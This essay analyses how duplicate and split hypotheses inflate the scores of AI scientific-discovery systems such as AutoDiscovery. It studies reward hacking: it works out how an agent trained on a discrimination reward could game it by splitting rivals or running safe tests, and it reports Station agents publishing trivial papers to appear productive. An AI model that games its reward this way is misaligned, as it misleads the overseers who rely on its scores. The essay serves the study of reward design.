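Because the second formula adds both sets of answers, a strong belief is hard to overturn. If the model initially favours the hypothesis, the finding counts only if the "true" answers from before and after add up to 30 or fewer. For the finding to count, a model that starts with 24 "true" answers can give at most 6 afterwards, and one that starts with 30 can give none. If the answers start split 15 to 15, any other split afterwards counts. So a finding counts most easily when the model has no firm view of the hypothesis, although refuting a firm belief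 would arguably be more surprising.

Agarwal and colleagues use an example to justify combining GPT-4o's answers from before and after it sees evidence. The model initially gave "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a belief of 0.96. After they showed it 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers averaged 0.51, as if the earlier belief had no influence. Combining the old and new answers gave 0.74, which they consider more reasonable after evenly balanced evidence.

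### Changed beliefs instead of eliminated rivals

AutoDiscovery evaluates one hypothesis at a time, and an experiment can score without ruling out any rival explanation, so this score is not a discrimination reward. But the total still depends on how the hypotheses are listed, so it has the same problem as the elimination count. If the system tests one surprising hypothesis in four wordings, it can record four surprising findings, because it samples the prior belief for each wording without mentioning earlier results.

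A conserved prior doesn't help here because these hypotheses, unlike the sixteen contaminants, aren't mutually exclusive. "Health predicts lifespan" and "health predicts lifespan among women" can both be true, and a model can reasonably give each a probability of 0.9. The double counting happens later, when the system scores the second result without accounting for the first. By the chain rule, the reward for the second result should be only the information it adds to the first, which is close to zero if the first already implies it.

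### How copies can steer the search

AutoDiscovery arranges its hypotheses in a tree, where each new hypothesis branches off from an earlier one. It decides where to add the next hypothesis with Monte Carlo tree search, a method often used in game-playing programs. Each branch has the score

S/N + C × √(2 ln(N_parent)/N)

where N is the number of hypotheses tested in the branch, S is the number that were surprising, and N_parent is the number tested in the larger branch that contains it. The first term is the average count, which directs the search towards branches that have produced surprises. The second is a bonus for branches with few tests, and the constant C sets its size. Another rule, progressive widening, limits how many children a hypothesis can have until the search has visited it more often.

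Consider a branch with four hypotheses, one of them surprising. Its average count is 1/4 = 0.25. If the model adds four copies of the surprising hypothesis and each is also surprising, the average rises to 5/8 = 0.625. With twelve copies instead of four, it would be 13/16 ≈ 0.81.

The bonus for rarely tested branches offsets some of the gain from the copies. If N_parent was 100 before the model added the four copies, the branch's total score rises only if C is below about 0.85. But a neighbouring branch with eight different hypotheses, two of them surprising, would get the same bonus, so the branch with the copies would score 0.375 higher whatever C is.

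This can happen even if the model isn't gaming the score, and AutoDiscovery doesn't train it on the score. It happens when the search returns to a part of the tree where the model has already repeated itself. The prompt tells the model not to repeat earlier experiment plans, but when the model writes a new hypothesis, it is given only the results on the path from the hypothesis's parent back to the root, so it may repeat an idea that another branch has already tested.

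In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the count with a continuous reward that grows with the change in the mean belief. They had found that many hypotheses fell close to the old cut-off, where the count discarded useful information. The new reward is less crude, but a copy that changes the belief by the same amount as the original still earns the same reward. They also changed the selection rule to follow promising chains of hypotheses further down the tree. This could increase the influence of copies if they make a chain look promising.

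### Merging duplicates after the search

The 2025 system looks for duplicates with hierarchical agglomerative clustering, which starts with every hypothesis in its own cluster and repeatedly proposes to merge the two clusters whose hypotheses have the closest text embeddings. For each proposed merger, AutoDiscovery gives GPT-4o one hypothesis from each cluster, with its context, variables and relationships listed separately, and asks several times whether the two are equivalent. It merges the clusters if more than 70% of the answers are "yes".

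The language model should catch opposite hypotheses that the embeddings place close together. The embeddings reduce the number of pairs the model has to compare, which could otherwise be as high as 124,750 for 500 hypotheses.

AutoDiscovery runs this procedure only once, after it has used the whole budget. In the example, merging the four copies with the original returns the branch to one surprising finding in four, so the final total is correct. But the merge comes too late to correct the reward that guided the search. The search has already run four tests on copies and may have run many more in the same branch because the branch's average was 0.625.

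The procedure may also fail to merge some duplicates. Suppose two hypotheses are paraphrases, and a third uses almost the same words as one of them but claims the opposite. If the clustering pairs the opposites first, GPT-4o should reject the merger. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the procedure then seems to skip later mergers that involve the rejected pair, so it may never compare the two paraphrases.

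### The same relationship in a smaller group

Agarwal and colleagues define a hypothesis as a relationship between variables in a certain context, such as a region or age group. Under the prompt for detecting duplicates, two hypotheses "must have identical contexts" to count as the same. The prompt for proposing experiments encourages the model to study subsets of the data because this creates "unique interesting context". The system can therefore test one relationship in many subgroups and keep every result as a separate finding.

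Even a small dataset offers many subgroups. With five yes/no attributes, there are 3^5 = 243 possible contexts, since a hypothesis can require "yes", require "no" or ignore each attribute. Twelve attributes give more than half a million. Many of these groups would contain too few cases for a useful test, but they could still produce surprising results. If the model expects a relationship, an analysis of a small group is more likely to find nothing significant, which could lower the model's belief below 1/2.

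This might matter in practice, because surprising findings more often moved the model from belief to disbelief than the reverse. Agarwal and colleagues don't report how many of their findings differed only in the subgroup, so we can't tell how much these inflated the total.

Ignoring context altogether would also be a mistake. If a treatment works in adults but not in children, those are two findings, and a doctor needs both. A subgroup result deserves separate credit when it differs from what the whole-population result would lead us to expect. The duplicate check doesn't make this comparison because it uses only the hypotheses, not their results.

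Agarwal and colleagues also wrote a program, as an alternative to LLM agents, that systematically divided data by context. It enumerated up to a million contexts and ran simple analyses, such as correlations, in under ten minutes. An LLM then turned the results into hypotheses. Many described the same variables and relationship in different contexts, and the researchers considered these to express the same general insight. After an LLM removed duplicates, an average of 109 unique surprising findings remained.

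The paper doesn't report how many there were before this step, or whether the LLM used the same prompt as in the main system. If it did, the requirement of identical contexts would have kept it from merging the cases the researchers considered repetitive, and some of the 109 would still be versions of one another. A looser rule would have produced a better count, but not one directly comparable with the main system's. The program also needed manual adjustments for each dataset and found mostly shallow patterns, so the researchers suggest using it for quick initial exploration.

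### More surprises or fewer repeats?

The main experiment used 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses for each. Agarwal and colleagues compared their tree search with four alternatives:

- Repeated sampling proposes each hypothesis without looking at earlier ones.
- Linear search builds a single chain, in which each hypothesis follows from the last.
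- Greedy tree search is the same as theirs but without the bonus for rarely tested branches.
- Beam search keeps the eight best hypotheses at each level and builds only on those.

AutoDiscovery's tree search produced 5% to 29% more unique surprising findings than the alternatives. It did best on 17 of the 21 datasets, and its rate of discovery fell very little as the search went on.

Tree search also produced very few duplicates, which suggests that they had little effect on the direction of the search in these runs. When Agarwal and colleagues counted unique hypotheses instead of unique surprising findings, the differences between methods were much the same. Much of tree search's advantage may therefore come from repeating hypotheses less often rather than from choosing more surprising ones.

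The results with o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before answering, suggest the same thing. With this model, tree search and greedy search produced about the same number of surprising findings. The researchers suspect that o4-mini proposes fewer duplicates, which would reduce tree search's advantage. They also expect greedy search to fall behind with a larger budget, but they didn't test this.

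Later work from the same group makes duplicates look like a bigger problem. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) call near-duplicates "a persistent source of wasted budget". They remove duplicates during the search and adjust beliefs for earlier findings.

### Checking pairs from the same cluster

The claim that tree search produced few duplicates depends on the accuracy of the procedure that detected them. To validate it, Agarwal and colleagues sampled 120 pairs of hypotheses from searches on five datasets. The procedure had grouped both hypotheses in each pair into the same cluster, which marked them as duplicates. One to three members of the team judged each pair and agreed with the procedure 91% of the time.

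This measures how often the procedure is right when it merges two hypotheses. The other 9% are probably false mergers, which make the count of unique findings too low. Missed duplicates make the count too high, but the sample can't reveal them because they are in different clusters. A procedure that merged only word-for-word repetitions would score 100% on this test while missing every paraphrase.

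To find missed duplicates, the judges would have to compare hypotheses from different clusters. Choosing pairs at random would be inefficient because most hypotheses in a search have little in common. It would be better to sample pairs that have similar embeddings, or pairs that share their variables and differ only in context. The judges would also need to decide in advance whether a relationship in a subgroup counts as a new finding.

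Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether the findings would surprise people. They had three annotators assess each of 1,620 hypotheses. All the annotators had a Master's degree or PhD in a technical field. About 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprising findings also surprised the annotators. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model described as surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were 11%, 15% and 21%, respectively.

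This is fairly good evidence that a measured change in belief works better than asking the model directly whether something is surprising. It doesn't show how many different discoveries the system made, because the annotators rated each hypothesis separately. If four copies of one finding all surprise them, the success rate is 100%.

### Related findings about hurricanes

Merging exact copies also does not settle what to do with findings that are related but not equivalent. Chen, Liu and Yang (2026), in *StatefulDiscovery*, ran AutoDiscovery on a dataset about whether hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people. One of its most surprising results concerned a U-shaped relationship between a name's femininity and property damage. The model's average belief in this hypothesis fell from 0.73 to 0.26. Its average belief in a similar curve for deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.42.

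AutoDiscovery scored these as separate surprises. Its duplicate check would also treat them as distinct, because damage and deaths are different variables. The two findings may still not be fully independent, since storms that cause more damage often kill more people.

Chen and colleagues designed their own system to group related hypotheses into investigations and compare alternative explanations. On the same data, it attributed the link between hurricane names and deaths to when the storms occurred. Hurricanes in the 1960s had only female names, and several were catastrophic.

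Across 40 tasks, an AI judge rated 64 of this system's 261 claims (24.5%) as both well supported and valuable, compared with 36 of AutoDiscovery's 387 (9.3%). The rate for an agent with no special search method was 12.3%. The comparison may understate AutoDiscovery's ability, because each task allowed only 40 runs of analysis code, while AutoDiscovery's tree search was designed for hundreds of hypotheses. AutoDiscovery also searches for changes in belief, rather than the support and value that the judge scored.

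A scorer that counted investigations instead of hypotheses could give the two hurricane curves one point between them. This would be a form of scoring by class, and it would have the same weakness if the agent were rewarded for each investigation, because in Chen and colleagues' system the agent itself decides whether a new pattern belongs to an existing investigation or starts another.

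## Scoring AutoDiscovery's findings again in the light of earlier ones

A scorer can reward each finding only for what it adds to earlier ones, without having to decide whether two hurricane findings belong to the same investigation. The second hurricane curve then earns less if the first already made it likely. In June 2026, Agarwal and colleagues applied this idea to AutoDiscovery. The original system ignored earlier results when it measured prior beliefs, so it could count a finding that followed from an earlier one as a new surprise.

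### Paying only for what is new

The chain rule for mutual information extends to any number of results:

I(θ; Y1, …, Yn) = I(θ; Y1) + I(θ; Y2 | Y1) + … + I(θ; Yn | Y1, …, Yn−1)

Here θ is the unknown fact and Y1 to Yn are the results in the order they arrive. Each term on the right is the expected information from one result, given all the results before it. If these terms are the agent's rewards, they add up to the joint information, however many tests the agent runs.

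Suppose an agent tests whether health predicts lifespan in a dataset, then tests the same hypothesis four more times in different words. Both answers are equally probable at the start, and the analysis never errs. If the scorer uses the original prior each time, every test earns 1 bit, for a total of 5. If the scorer takes earlier results into account, the first test earns 1 bit and the other four earn nothing, because their results are already certain.

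*Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proves that if the results are independent given θ, the sum of their separate scores exceeds the joint information by their total correlation. Total correlation is the sum of the results' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. Here it is 5 − 1 = 4 bits.

Repeating a test can still provide information if measurements are noisy. If each of five studies uses a new sample and errs one time in ten, the first provides 0.53 bits, the second 0.21 and the fifth 0.03. Together the five provide 0.96 bits, whereas scoring each separately would award 2.66 bits for a question with only 1 bit to learn. But AutoDiscovery's copies all use the same dataset, so repeating an analysis adds nothing even if the data are noisy.

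Researchers in active learning, where a program chooses which examples a person should label, ran into the same problem earlier. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, studied a method that scores each unlabelled image by how much its label is expected to reveal about a neural network's parameters. They made a dataset of handwritten digits in which every image appeared three times with slight noise. Picking the ten highest-scoring images at a time worked worse than picking at random, while scoring the ten jointly still worked well. Joint scoring also helped with the original digits, reaching 95% accuracy with a median of 200 labelled images instead of 250.

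The two methods are identical if the program picks one image at a time and updates its model after each label. AutoDiscovery tested hypotheses one at a time but never updated its priors, so it scored its findings as if it had chosen them all in one batch.

*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) shows that joint scoring can still select similar examples where the labels are noisy. The paper treats this repetition as a fault, but some of it may be useful, since a second noisy study was still worth 0.21 bits.

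### A prior that includes earlier results

Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate each hypothesis several times on a five-step scale from "definitely false" (0) to "definitely true" (1). The average is the model's belief, and a finding counts as surprising if the test changes this belief by at least 0.3. To update the prior, they retrieved the 25 earlier hypotheses whose text embeddings were most similar to the new one's. They listed these in the prompt with the belief that each had after its test, and told the model to trust this evidence when it was relevant, and its own knowledge when that was more convincing.

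Suppose a test lowers the belief in a hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.2. With the original prior, testing four copies of it brings the number of surprises to five. With an updated prior, the model should start each copy near 0.2, so none of them counts as a surprise. Copies can then lower a branch's score, because they use up tests without adding surprises. In the earlier example, four copies raised a branch's average count from 0.25 to 0.625, but with updated priors they would reduce it to 0.125.

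Some findings barely pass the threshold. Belief in the hurricane curve for deaths, for example, fell by 0.31. If the result for damage had already lowered the starting belief from 0.73 to 0.70, the deaths curve would not have passed.

Agarwal and colleagues examined 7,500 hypotheses from five domains, including archaeology, freshwater fish and mortgage lending. Updating the prior reduced the number of surprising findings by about 37%. The following breakdown is rounded to whole numbers and comes from three runs in each domain, each with a budget of 200 hypotheses.

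| Findings | Average per run |
|---|---|
| Surprising with the original prior | 85 |
| No longer surprising after updating | 46 |
| Surprising only after updating | 14 |
| Surprising with the updated prior | 53 |

The 37% drop is therefore a net figure. Updating removed 53.5% of the original surprises and added new ones equal to 16% of the original number. About a quarter of the surprises in the last row would not have counted as surprises before updating.

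Agarwal and colleagues treat the added surprises as a sign of misaligned evidence, because the earlier findings moved the belief away from the eventual result. That is probably right when the earlier findings were irrelevant. But even an ideal reasoner would find some results more surprising after seeing others. If a treatment works in adults, it is reasonable to expect it to work in children, so a failure in children becomes more surprising. Agarwal and colleagues don't separate reasonable changes in belief like this one from mistakes.

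Giving the model more evidence didn't always help. Compared with the original prior, including the 25 most similar earlier findings in the prompt reduced surprises by an average of 31.8 per run, while including every earlier finding reduced them by 28.2. Mem0, a system that extracts and organises information from earlier interactions, reduced them by 23.5. In longer runs of 800 hypotheses, the full list left about 23 more surprises than the selection of 25 and used more than eight times as many tokens. More evidence should on average bring an ideal reasoner closer to the result, so the model apparently doesn't use long lists well.

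### Implied findings and near-copies

Updating the prior reduces the reward for implied findings as well as near-copies. An implied finding is a different claim that earlier results already made likely. For example, anyone who has confirmed that health predicts lifespan will probably expect it to do so among women.

The 37% covers both kinds of finding, and the study doesn't report how many there were of each, so the figure isn't an estimate of how much splitting inflated AutoDiscovery's count. An agent could remove every paraphrase and still collect many surprises that would not count under an updated prior.

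Agarwal and colleagues also asked experts in neuroscience and social science about 50 hypotheses in each field. For each hypothesis, the experts saw the five most similar earlier ones and their results. They changed their beliefs in 48% of cases in neuroscience and 52% in social science. AutoDiscovery had classed 44 of the neuroscience hypotheses and 32 of the social science ones as surprising. The experts judged earlier results informative about 13 of the 44 (29.5%) and 8 of the 32 (25%).

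With samples this small, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly 18% to 44% for neuroscience and from 13% to 42% for social science. It is also unclear what the experts agreed to. The paper's introduction calls these findings "substantially implied" by earlier ones, but the description of the study makes only the weaker claim that the earlier evidence would be informative. The appendix reserved for details contains only "TBA", so we don't know the number of experts or the wording of the questions.

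Still, the study supports the diagnosis, since the experts thought that earlier results bore on a substantial minority of the "surprises". Updating on earlier findings had a larger effect on the model, removing more than half of its original surprises. The model may adjust too much in response to earlier findings, but the comparison is loose because the fields differed and the model received 25 earlier findings instead of five.

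### A better reward that didn't improve the search

Agarwal and colleagues then used the updated prior to guide the search. They replaced the original reward with one based on updated beliefs and left everything else unchanged. The two versions explored different hypotheses but produced almost the same number of surprises, even when both were judged with updated beliefs.

This is probably because the reward has little effect on what AutoDiscovery tests. It helps determine which earlier hypothesis to build on, but the system then picks at random from follow-up hypotheses that the model has already written. If some of these are copies, the system may test one, and the waste shows up in the reward only after the test.

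This doesn't show that such a reward would fail in training. AutoDiscovery doesn't train its model on the reward, so the model can't learn from low scores to stop writing copies. A model trained with a reward based on updated beliefs might propose fewer copies, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't test this.

### Choosing before testing

They did get an improvement by changing how the search chooses among the candidates:

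- Duplicate removal runs AutoDiscovery's clustering procedure at every step instead of once at the end. It discards candidates that match a tested hypothesis or another candidate.
- Belief-update filtering compares the model's original belief in a candidate with its updated belief. If they differ by more than 0.2, the system skips the candidate, on the grounds that earlier findings have probably already revealed the answer.
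- Diversity maximisation picks the candidate with the lowest average similarity to its 25 nearest tested hypotheses.

The researchers compared these searches in the same five domains, with three runs of 500 tests in each. GPT-4o proposed and ran the analyses, and GPT-5-mini supplied the beliefs. The full method produced about 41 more surprises per run than the original search, a gain of 31%, and about 21 more than the original search with duplicate removal, a gain of 13%. Working back from these figures gives approximate totals:

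| Search method | Surprises per 500 tests, with updated beliefs |
|---|---|
| Original | 134 |
| Original with duplicate removal during the search | 154 |
| All three changes | 175 |

So duplicate removal contributed about 20 of the extra surprises, and the other two changes together contributed about as many. (The paper credits 17.26 percentage points to the other two, but it gets this number by subtracting percentages that have different baselines.)

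Agarwal and colleagues also removed one component at a time from the full method. They give the order of the losses but show their sizes only in a graph. Leaving out duplicate removal hurt most, followed by filtering and then diversity maximisation. Going back to the original reward made little difference. For this system, avoiding redundant tests mattered more than scoring them correctly afterwards.

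### Why the filter misses some copies

Some duplicates get through even when a search skips implied findings and prefers unfamiliar ones, so the search still needs a separate check for them.

Suppose the model gives a hypothesis a belief of 0.9, and the test confirms it. A copy of that hypothesis will then have an original belief of 0.9 and an updated belief of about 0.9. The difference is close to zero, so the filter lets the copy through. The copy won't count as a surprise, but it will still use up a test.

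Diversity maximisation can miss a copy of an earlier hypothesis because it averages similarity over 25 neighbours. Suppose the copy has a similarity of 0.98 to the original and 0.3 to the other 24, for an average of 0.33. A new hypothesis with a similarity of 0.4 to all 25 of its neighbours scores as less novel, so the search would choose the copy. Scoring candidates by their single nearest neighbour would catch the copy, but it would also penalise opposites and other hypotheses that have similar wording but different content.

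The filter also doesn't account for whether earlier findings moved the model's beliefs in the right direction. Suppose they raise its belief in a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.8, and a test would lower it to 0.1. The surprise would be 0.4 with the original prior and 0.7 with the updated one. The filter discards this hypothesis before the test because the belief has already changed so much, although the result would have been among the most surprising of the run.

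Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence that such losses are outweighed. In their data, the share of hypotheses that remained surprising fell as the difference between the two beliefs grew. The decline started at a difference of about 0.2, so they chose that as the threshold. They acknowledge that the method may suppress hypotheses that deserve another look because of stronger or conflicting evidence.

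The 31% gain needs some caution too, because the filter and the final count use the same belief model and the same method of retrieving earlier findings. A search that avoids whatever is implied according to this model should do well when the same model is used for the count. The hypotheses were also less similar to one another on average, but the search had selected for low similarity. Another measure of diversity, the volume the hypotheses occupy once their embeddings are reduced to three dimensions, didn't differ meaningfully between the methods. A stronger test would be to have people judge how many findings were new to them given the rest of the run, without knowing which search produced each finding.

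### Beliefs that depend on the model

The chain rule guarantees that an exact copy earns no reward, but only if the scorer updates its beliefs correctly. AutoDiscovery relies on a language model for these updates. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they revise beliefs from evidence in the prompt. Models that could reason at length and run code did much better. On the simpler version of a task with invented protein classes, reasoning models exactly matched the correct probabilities calculated by the researchers.

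This is encouraging, but AutoDiscovery's task is less well defined. Nobody supplies the probability that one finding about mortgages would hold if another did, so the model has to estimate how strongly the two findings are connected. Agarwal and colleagues also set the model's reasoning effort to low to reduce costs.

Models can also fail to update their beliefs. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* found that in about a quarter of an agent's failures on two benchmarks, the agent recognised that evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but did not revise its belief. In AutoDiscovery, this failure would let copies count again. If the first test should have lowered the belief from 0.8 to 0.2, but the model starts the copy at 0.6, the copy still produces a shift of 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2.

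An agent trained on this reward that supplied its own beliefs would therefore benefit from learning slowly. AutoDiscovery avoids this incentive because one model proposes hypotheses, another supplies the beliefs, and neither trains on the reward. Anyone who uses this scheme to train an agent should probably keep the belief model separate and fixed.

Copies can also distort the updated prior. If five of the 25 retrieved findings paraphrase one result, the model may count them as five independent pieces of evidence and become too confident about a related hypothesis. That hypothesis could then be scored as already implied, or as a surprise if the result disagrees. Removing duplicates during the search also reduces this problem.

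### The order of the tests

When tests are rewarded by expected information, their order affects how much reward each one gets but not the total. The first version of a finding gets the full reward and later versions get nothing. In AutoDiscovery's tree, the branch that happens to test an idea first gets the credit and attracts more tests, even if another branch would have reached the same idea one step later.

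A designer could average each test's reward over all possible orders, which economists call the Shapley value. The finding and its four copies would then receive 0.2 bits each. This is fairer to the branches, but if several agents share the reward, an agent can again gain by copying its finding. Two agents with the same finding would each receive half a bit, but if one of them submitted five versions, it would receive five sixths of a bit. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves that a modified form, the "Robust Shapley value", removes the gain from replicating one's own data.

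AutoDiscovery's total count of surprises can depend on the order of its tests, because it counts shifts in belief that pass a threshold instead of adding up information. Suppose one test would lower the belief in a hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.4, which counts as a surprise. If the search first tests a related hypothesis, and the result isn't surprising itself but lowers this belief to 0.6, the later test shifts it by only 0.2. The search then records no surprise, although the final belief is the same. A continuous reward would at least give some credit for each step.

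### Finding the relevant results

The updated prior also depends on which earlier findings the system retrieves, and the system selects them by text similarity. Suppose the search has already found in the hurricane data that storms in the 1960s killed unusually many people. Since those storms all had female names, this makes a link between feminine names and deaths much more likely. But the two hypotheses share few words, so the earlier one may not be among the 25 that the model receives. If it isn't, the link would count as a full surprise. An agent trained on the reward could learn to exploit this by describing related findings in unrelated terms.

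*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* proposes a system, EpiCompass, that relies less on wording. It checks each new hypothesis against every experiment so far and labels each result as supporting, conflicting or neutral. In its benchmarks, a hypothesis is a formula or program that predicts the result of any permitted experiment, so two differently worded versions of one formula make the same predictions. AutoDiscovery's hypotheses are sentences about a dataset, and most of them don't predict what an analysis of other variables will find. To check them the same way, someone would first have to work out those predictions or ask a language model to.

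## Agents that write their own rival hypotheses and choose their own tests

An agent trained on a discrimination reward, unlike AutoDiscovery's model, can have a reason to write copies of a rival hypothesis on purpose, especially if it both lists the rivals and chooses the test. The reward calculations and numerical examples below are derived from the definitions of the scores, not taken from a published source.

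### When another variant pays

Suppose the scorer pays r for every rival that a test eliminates. Writing one more variant of a rival costs the agent c, and the agent expects its favourite hypothesis to survive the test with probability q. If the favourite survives, the new variant falls with the other variants and earns r. If the favourite fails, the variant survives and earns nothing. On average, the variant adds

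q × r − c

to the agent's reward, so writing it pays whenever qr is greater than c.

In the yeast example, let r be 1 point, c 0.05 points and q 70%. With a single contaminant hypothesis, the agent expects 1 point, because the test rules out either A or B. Each extra variant adds 0.65 points after subtracting c. With sixteen variants, the agent expects 11.5 points, minus 0.75 for writing the extra fifteen. The hundredth variant adds as much as the second, so the agent has no reason to stop adding them.

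Under some other scores, each further variant adds less reward, which gives the agent a point at which to stop splitting. The rewards in the table are calculated with the same q and c, at 1 point per bit. Without splitting, the reward in every row would be 1 point.

| Score | Most profitable number of variants | Expected reward after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination count | No limit | No limit |
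| Version-space score | 19 | 2.15 |
| Entropy drop, conserved prior | 6 | 1.27 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, conserved prior | 1 | 1 |

If variants become ten times cheaper to write, the 19 rises to about 200 and the 6 to 58.

An agent that chooses its own tests has a second way to inflate its reward. Suppose it can run either a safe test, which it is 95% sure its favourite hypothesis will survive, or an open test, where it thinks the chances are even, but not both. By the agent's own probabilities, the safe test provides 0.29 bits of information and the open test 1 bit. With one rival on the list, the agent scores 1 point on the elimination count from either test. With sixteen variants of that rival, it scores an average of 15.25 points from the safe test and 8.5 from the open test. The agent now does better by running the test whose result it can already guess, which discrimination rewards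 were supposed to discourage.

### Variants that nobody intended

Language models also repeat themselves when they aren't rewarded for it. In 2024, researchers at Stanford asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. After the researchers removed ideas whose text embeddings were too similar, only about 200 per topic (5%) remained.

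Such a large sample makes some repetition unavoidable. If a model chose at random among 200 ideas, 20 attempts would yield about 19 different ones. But a narrow scientific question may have far fewer plausible answers. If Szilard was right that a cell could make proteins in only about five ways, a list of 20 plausible hypotheses would contain about 15 repeats.

Two studies from 2026 look at how varied models' ideas are, although neither counts duplicates. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the titles and abstracts of a few related papers and asked for a new idea. They compared the models' ideas with those in 11,683 published papers that built on the same work. One of the nine models, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted the motivation behind every idea, human or AI, into one of seven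 categories, such as a missing explanation or a lack of evidence.

Converted into effective numbers, the entropy figures correspond to 6.1 equally common categories for the human ideas and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models' ideas. A need to connect separate lines of research motivated 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model, compared with 12% of the human ideas. Two ideas in one category can be completely different, so these figures don't measure how many near-copies a list of hypotheses would contain. But they suggest that a model asked for rival hypotheses may keep proposing the same few kinds.

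*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares product ideas for college students from humans and language models. It measures diversity as one minus the average similarity between the ideas' embeddings. Human ideas scored 0.77, and the original GPT-4's scored 0.59. Most later models scored higher than GPT-4, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, reached 0.76. But o3-mini scored only 0.50, partly because it kept proposing desk organisers. The newest model tested dates from February 2025, so current models may differ.

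Ideas pooled from four developers' models were about as diverse as the human ideas. Asking for each idea in a separate session, so that the model couldn't see its earlier ones, sharply reduced diversity. Systems that collect hypotheses by sampling a model many times in parallel may have the same problem.

### Who writes the rivals and who picks the test

*LLM-AutoSciLab* samples hypotheses in this way. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* presents EpiCompass, which also samples several candidates but uses the same model to judge them. Three other systems from 2026 divide the work differently. In *LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026), language models write the hypotheses and a conventional program chooses the experiment. ARIA, the British research funding agency, built Albert to explore simulated worlds with invented laws and describes it in *Can an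 AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies Station, an environment where six agents pursue their own research topics and publish papers for one another.

| System | Who writes the rivals | Who scores or chooses | Could copies change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab | A small model samples them; a larger one names a primary hypothesis and alternatives | A formula measures disagreement between predictions | Yes, unless the system merges them first |
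| EpiCompass | One model, four candidates at a time | The same model | Yes |
| LLM-IDEA | A group of language-model roles | A program ranks the proposed experiments | No, but extra parameters could |
| Albert | A "Theorist" role | A "Director" role | Possibly; the Director uses its judgement |
| Station | Each agent, for its own topic | Each agent, without a task score | There is no list-based score to inflate |

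LLM-AutoSciLab's small model writes up to twenty hypotheses in batches of five. The system then groups formulas that have the same form and differ only in their constants. This catches many copies but misses some equivalent formulas. For example, V × S / (K + S) and V / (1 + K/S) are the same function, but standardising the constants doesn't make them look alike.

To choose an experiment, the system calculates the standard deviation of the logarithms of the hypotheses' predictions. The paper describes both a raw list of hypotheses and a merged one but doesn't specify which this calculation uses, and the choice of list can change which experiment the system runs. Suppose there are three formulas, A, B and C. One experiment separates A's prediction from the other two by a factor of 10, and another separates C's by a factor of 12. If each formula appears once, the scores are 0.47 and 0.51, so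 the system runs the second experiment. If the raw list contains five versions of A, four of B and one of C, the scores are 0.50 and 0.32, so it runs the first.

Copies of a hypothesis can affect EpiCompass even though its beliefs always add up to 1, because it treats the hypothesis with the highest belief as its main one. Suppose A has a belief of 0.4 and B has 0.6. If B is split into two copies with 0.3 each, A becomes the main hypothesis, although B is still more probable overall. Conserving the prior doesn't protect a system that selects the single most probable entry, and an agent could promote its favourite by splitting the leading rival.

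LLM-IDEA gives an experiment one point for each independent combination of parameters it could identify, rather than counting hypotheses. To find these combinations, its program takes one model of the system at a time and calculates how much each predicted measurement would change if each parameter changed slightly. Adding a copy of a hypothesis doesn't change the score. Replacing a constant k with a product k1 × k2 doesn't change it either, because the data still determine only the product.

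Adding parameters that some experiment can identify but nobody needs would be the equivalent of splitting. If the model of the yeast has a separate rate for each contaminant, an experiment that measures all sixteen rates can earn sixteen points, while an experiment that only settles whether the yeast lacks a nutrient may earn one.

In Albert, the Theorist writes several hypotheses with an experiment for each, and the Director chooses which to test. A Technician then runs the experiment under instructions not to invent its own plan. If an operator trained the underlying model on one shared reward, the Theorist and the Director would both gain from a longer list of hypotheses, even though their roles are separate.

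The way ARIA scores Albert's final theory creates another incentive to write variants. Each world has about five hidden rules, and the score counts how many of them the theory contains, with no penalty for wrong rules. An agent that has narrowed a rule down to eight versions can submit all eight and get full credit if one is right. ARIA doesn't report that Albert did this.

Station has no task score, but Du and Chung still describe reward hacking, which means collecting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Every 50 rounds, each agent must review its own work in response to a prompt. According to one of these prompts, Station's agents have often hacked rewards, for example by publishing trivial or flawed papers or by writing endless diagnostic tools to appear productive. Du and Chung don't give a count or say that any of the papers were near-copies. An expert rated 24 of the agents'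 research proposals and gave three quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because they focused on minor details.

All five systems use existing language models without training them on a discrimination reward. Hartmann and colleagues and Kriz and colleagues did train models on Twenty Questions, but neither group tested whether a model would learn to split rivals. In one case, training reinforced the questions but not the lists of candidates, and in the other, the researchers fixed the list. The prediction that an agent would learn to split rivals comes from the formulas, and none of these experiments has shown it happening.

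Researchers could test this fairly easily by training one agent to maximize the elimination count and another to maximize the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a conserved prior, then checking whether near-copies become more common in the first agent's lists. Until someone does this, we won't know how quickly an agent would learn to split hypotheses, or whether it would instead learn an easier strategy, such as adding strawmen.

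### A split worth rewarding

A rule that never rewarded tests for distinguishing between variants would discourage good science. Diabetes, for example, has several types with different causes and treatments. In type 1, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, so patients need insulin to survive. In type 2, the body responds poorly to insulin, and many patients manage the disease with diet, exercise and other drugs. In 1936, the British physician Harold Himsworth gave patients glucose and insulin together. Blood sugar rose much less in some patients than in others, which suggested that diabetes was more than one disease.

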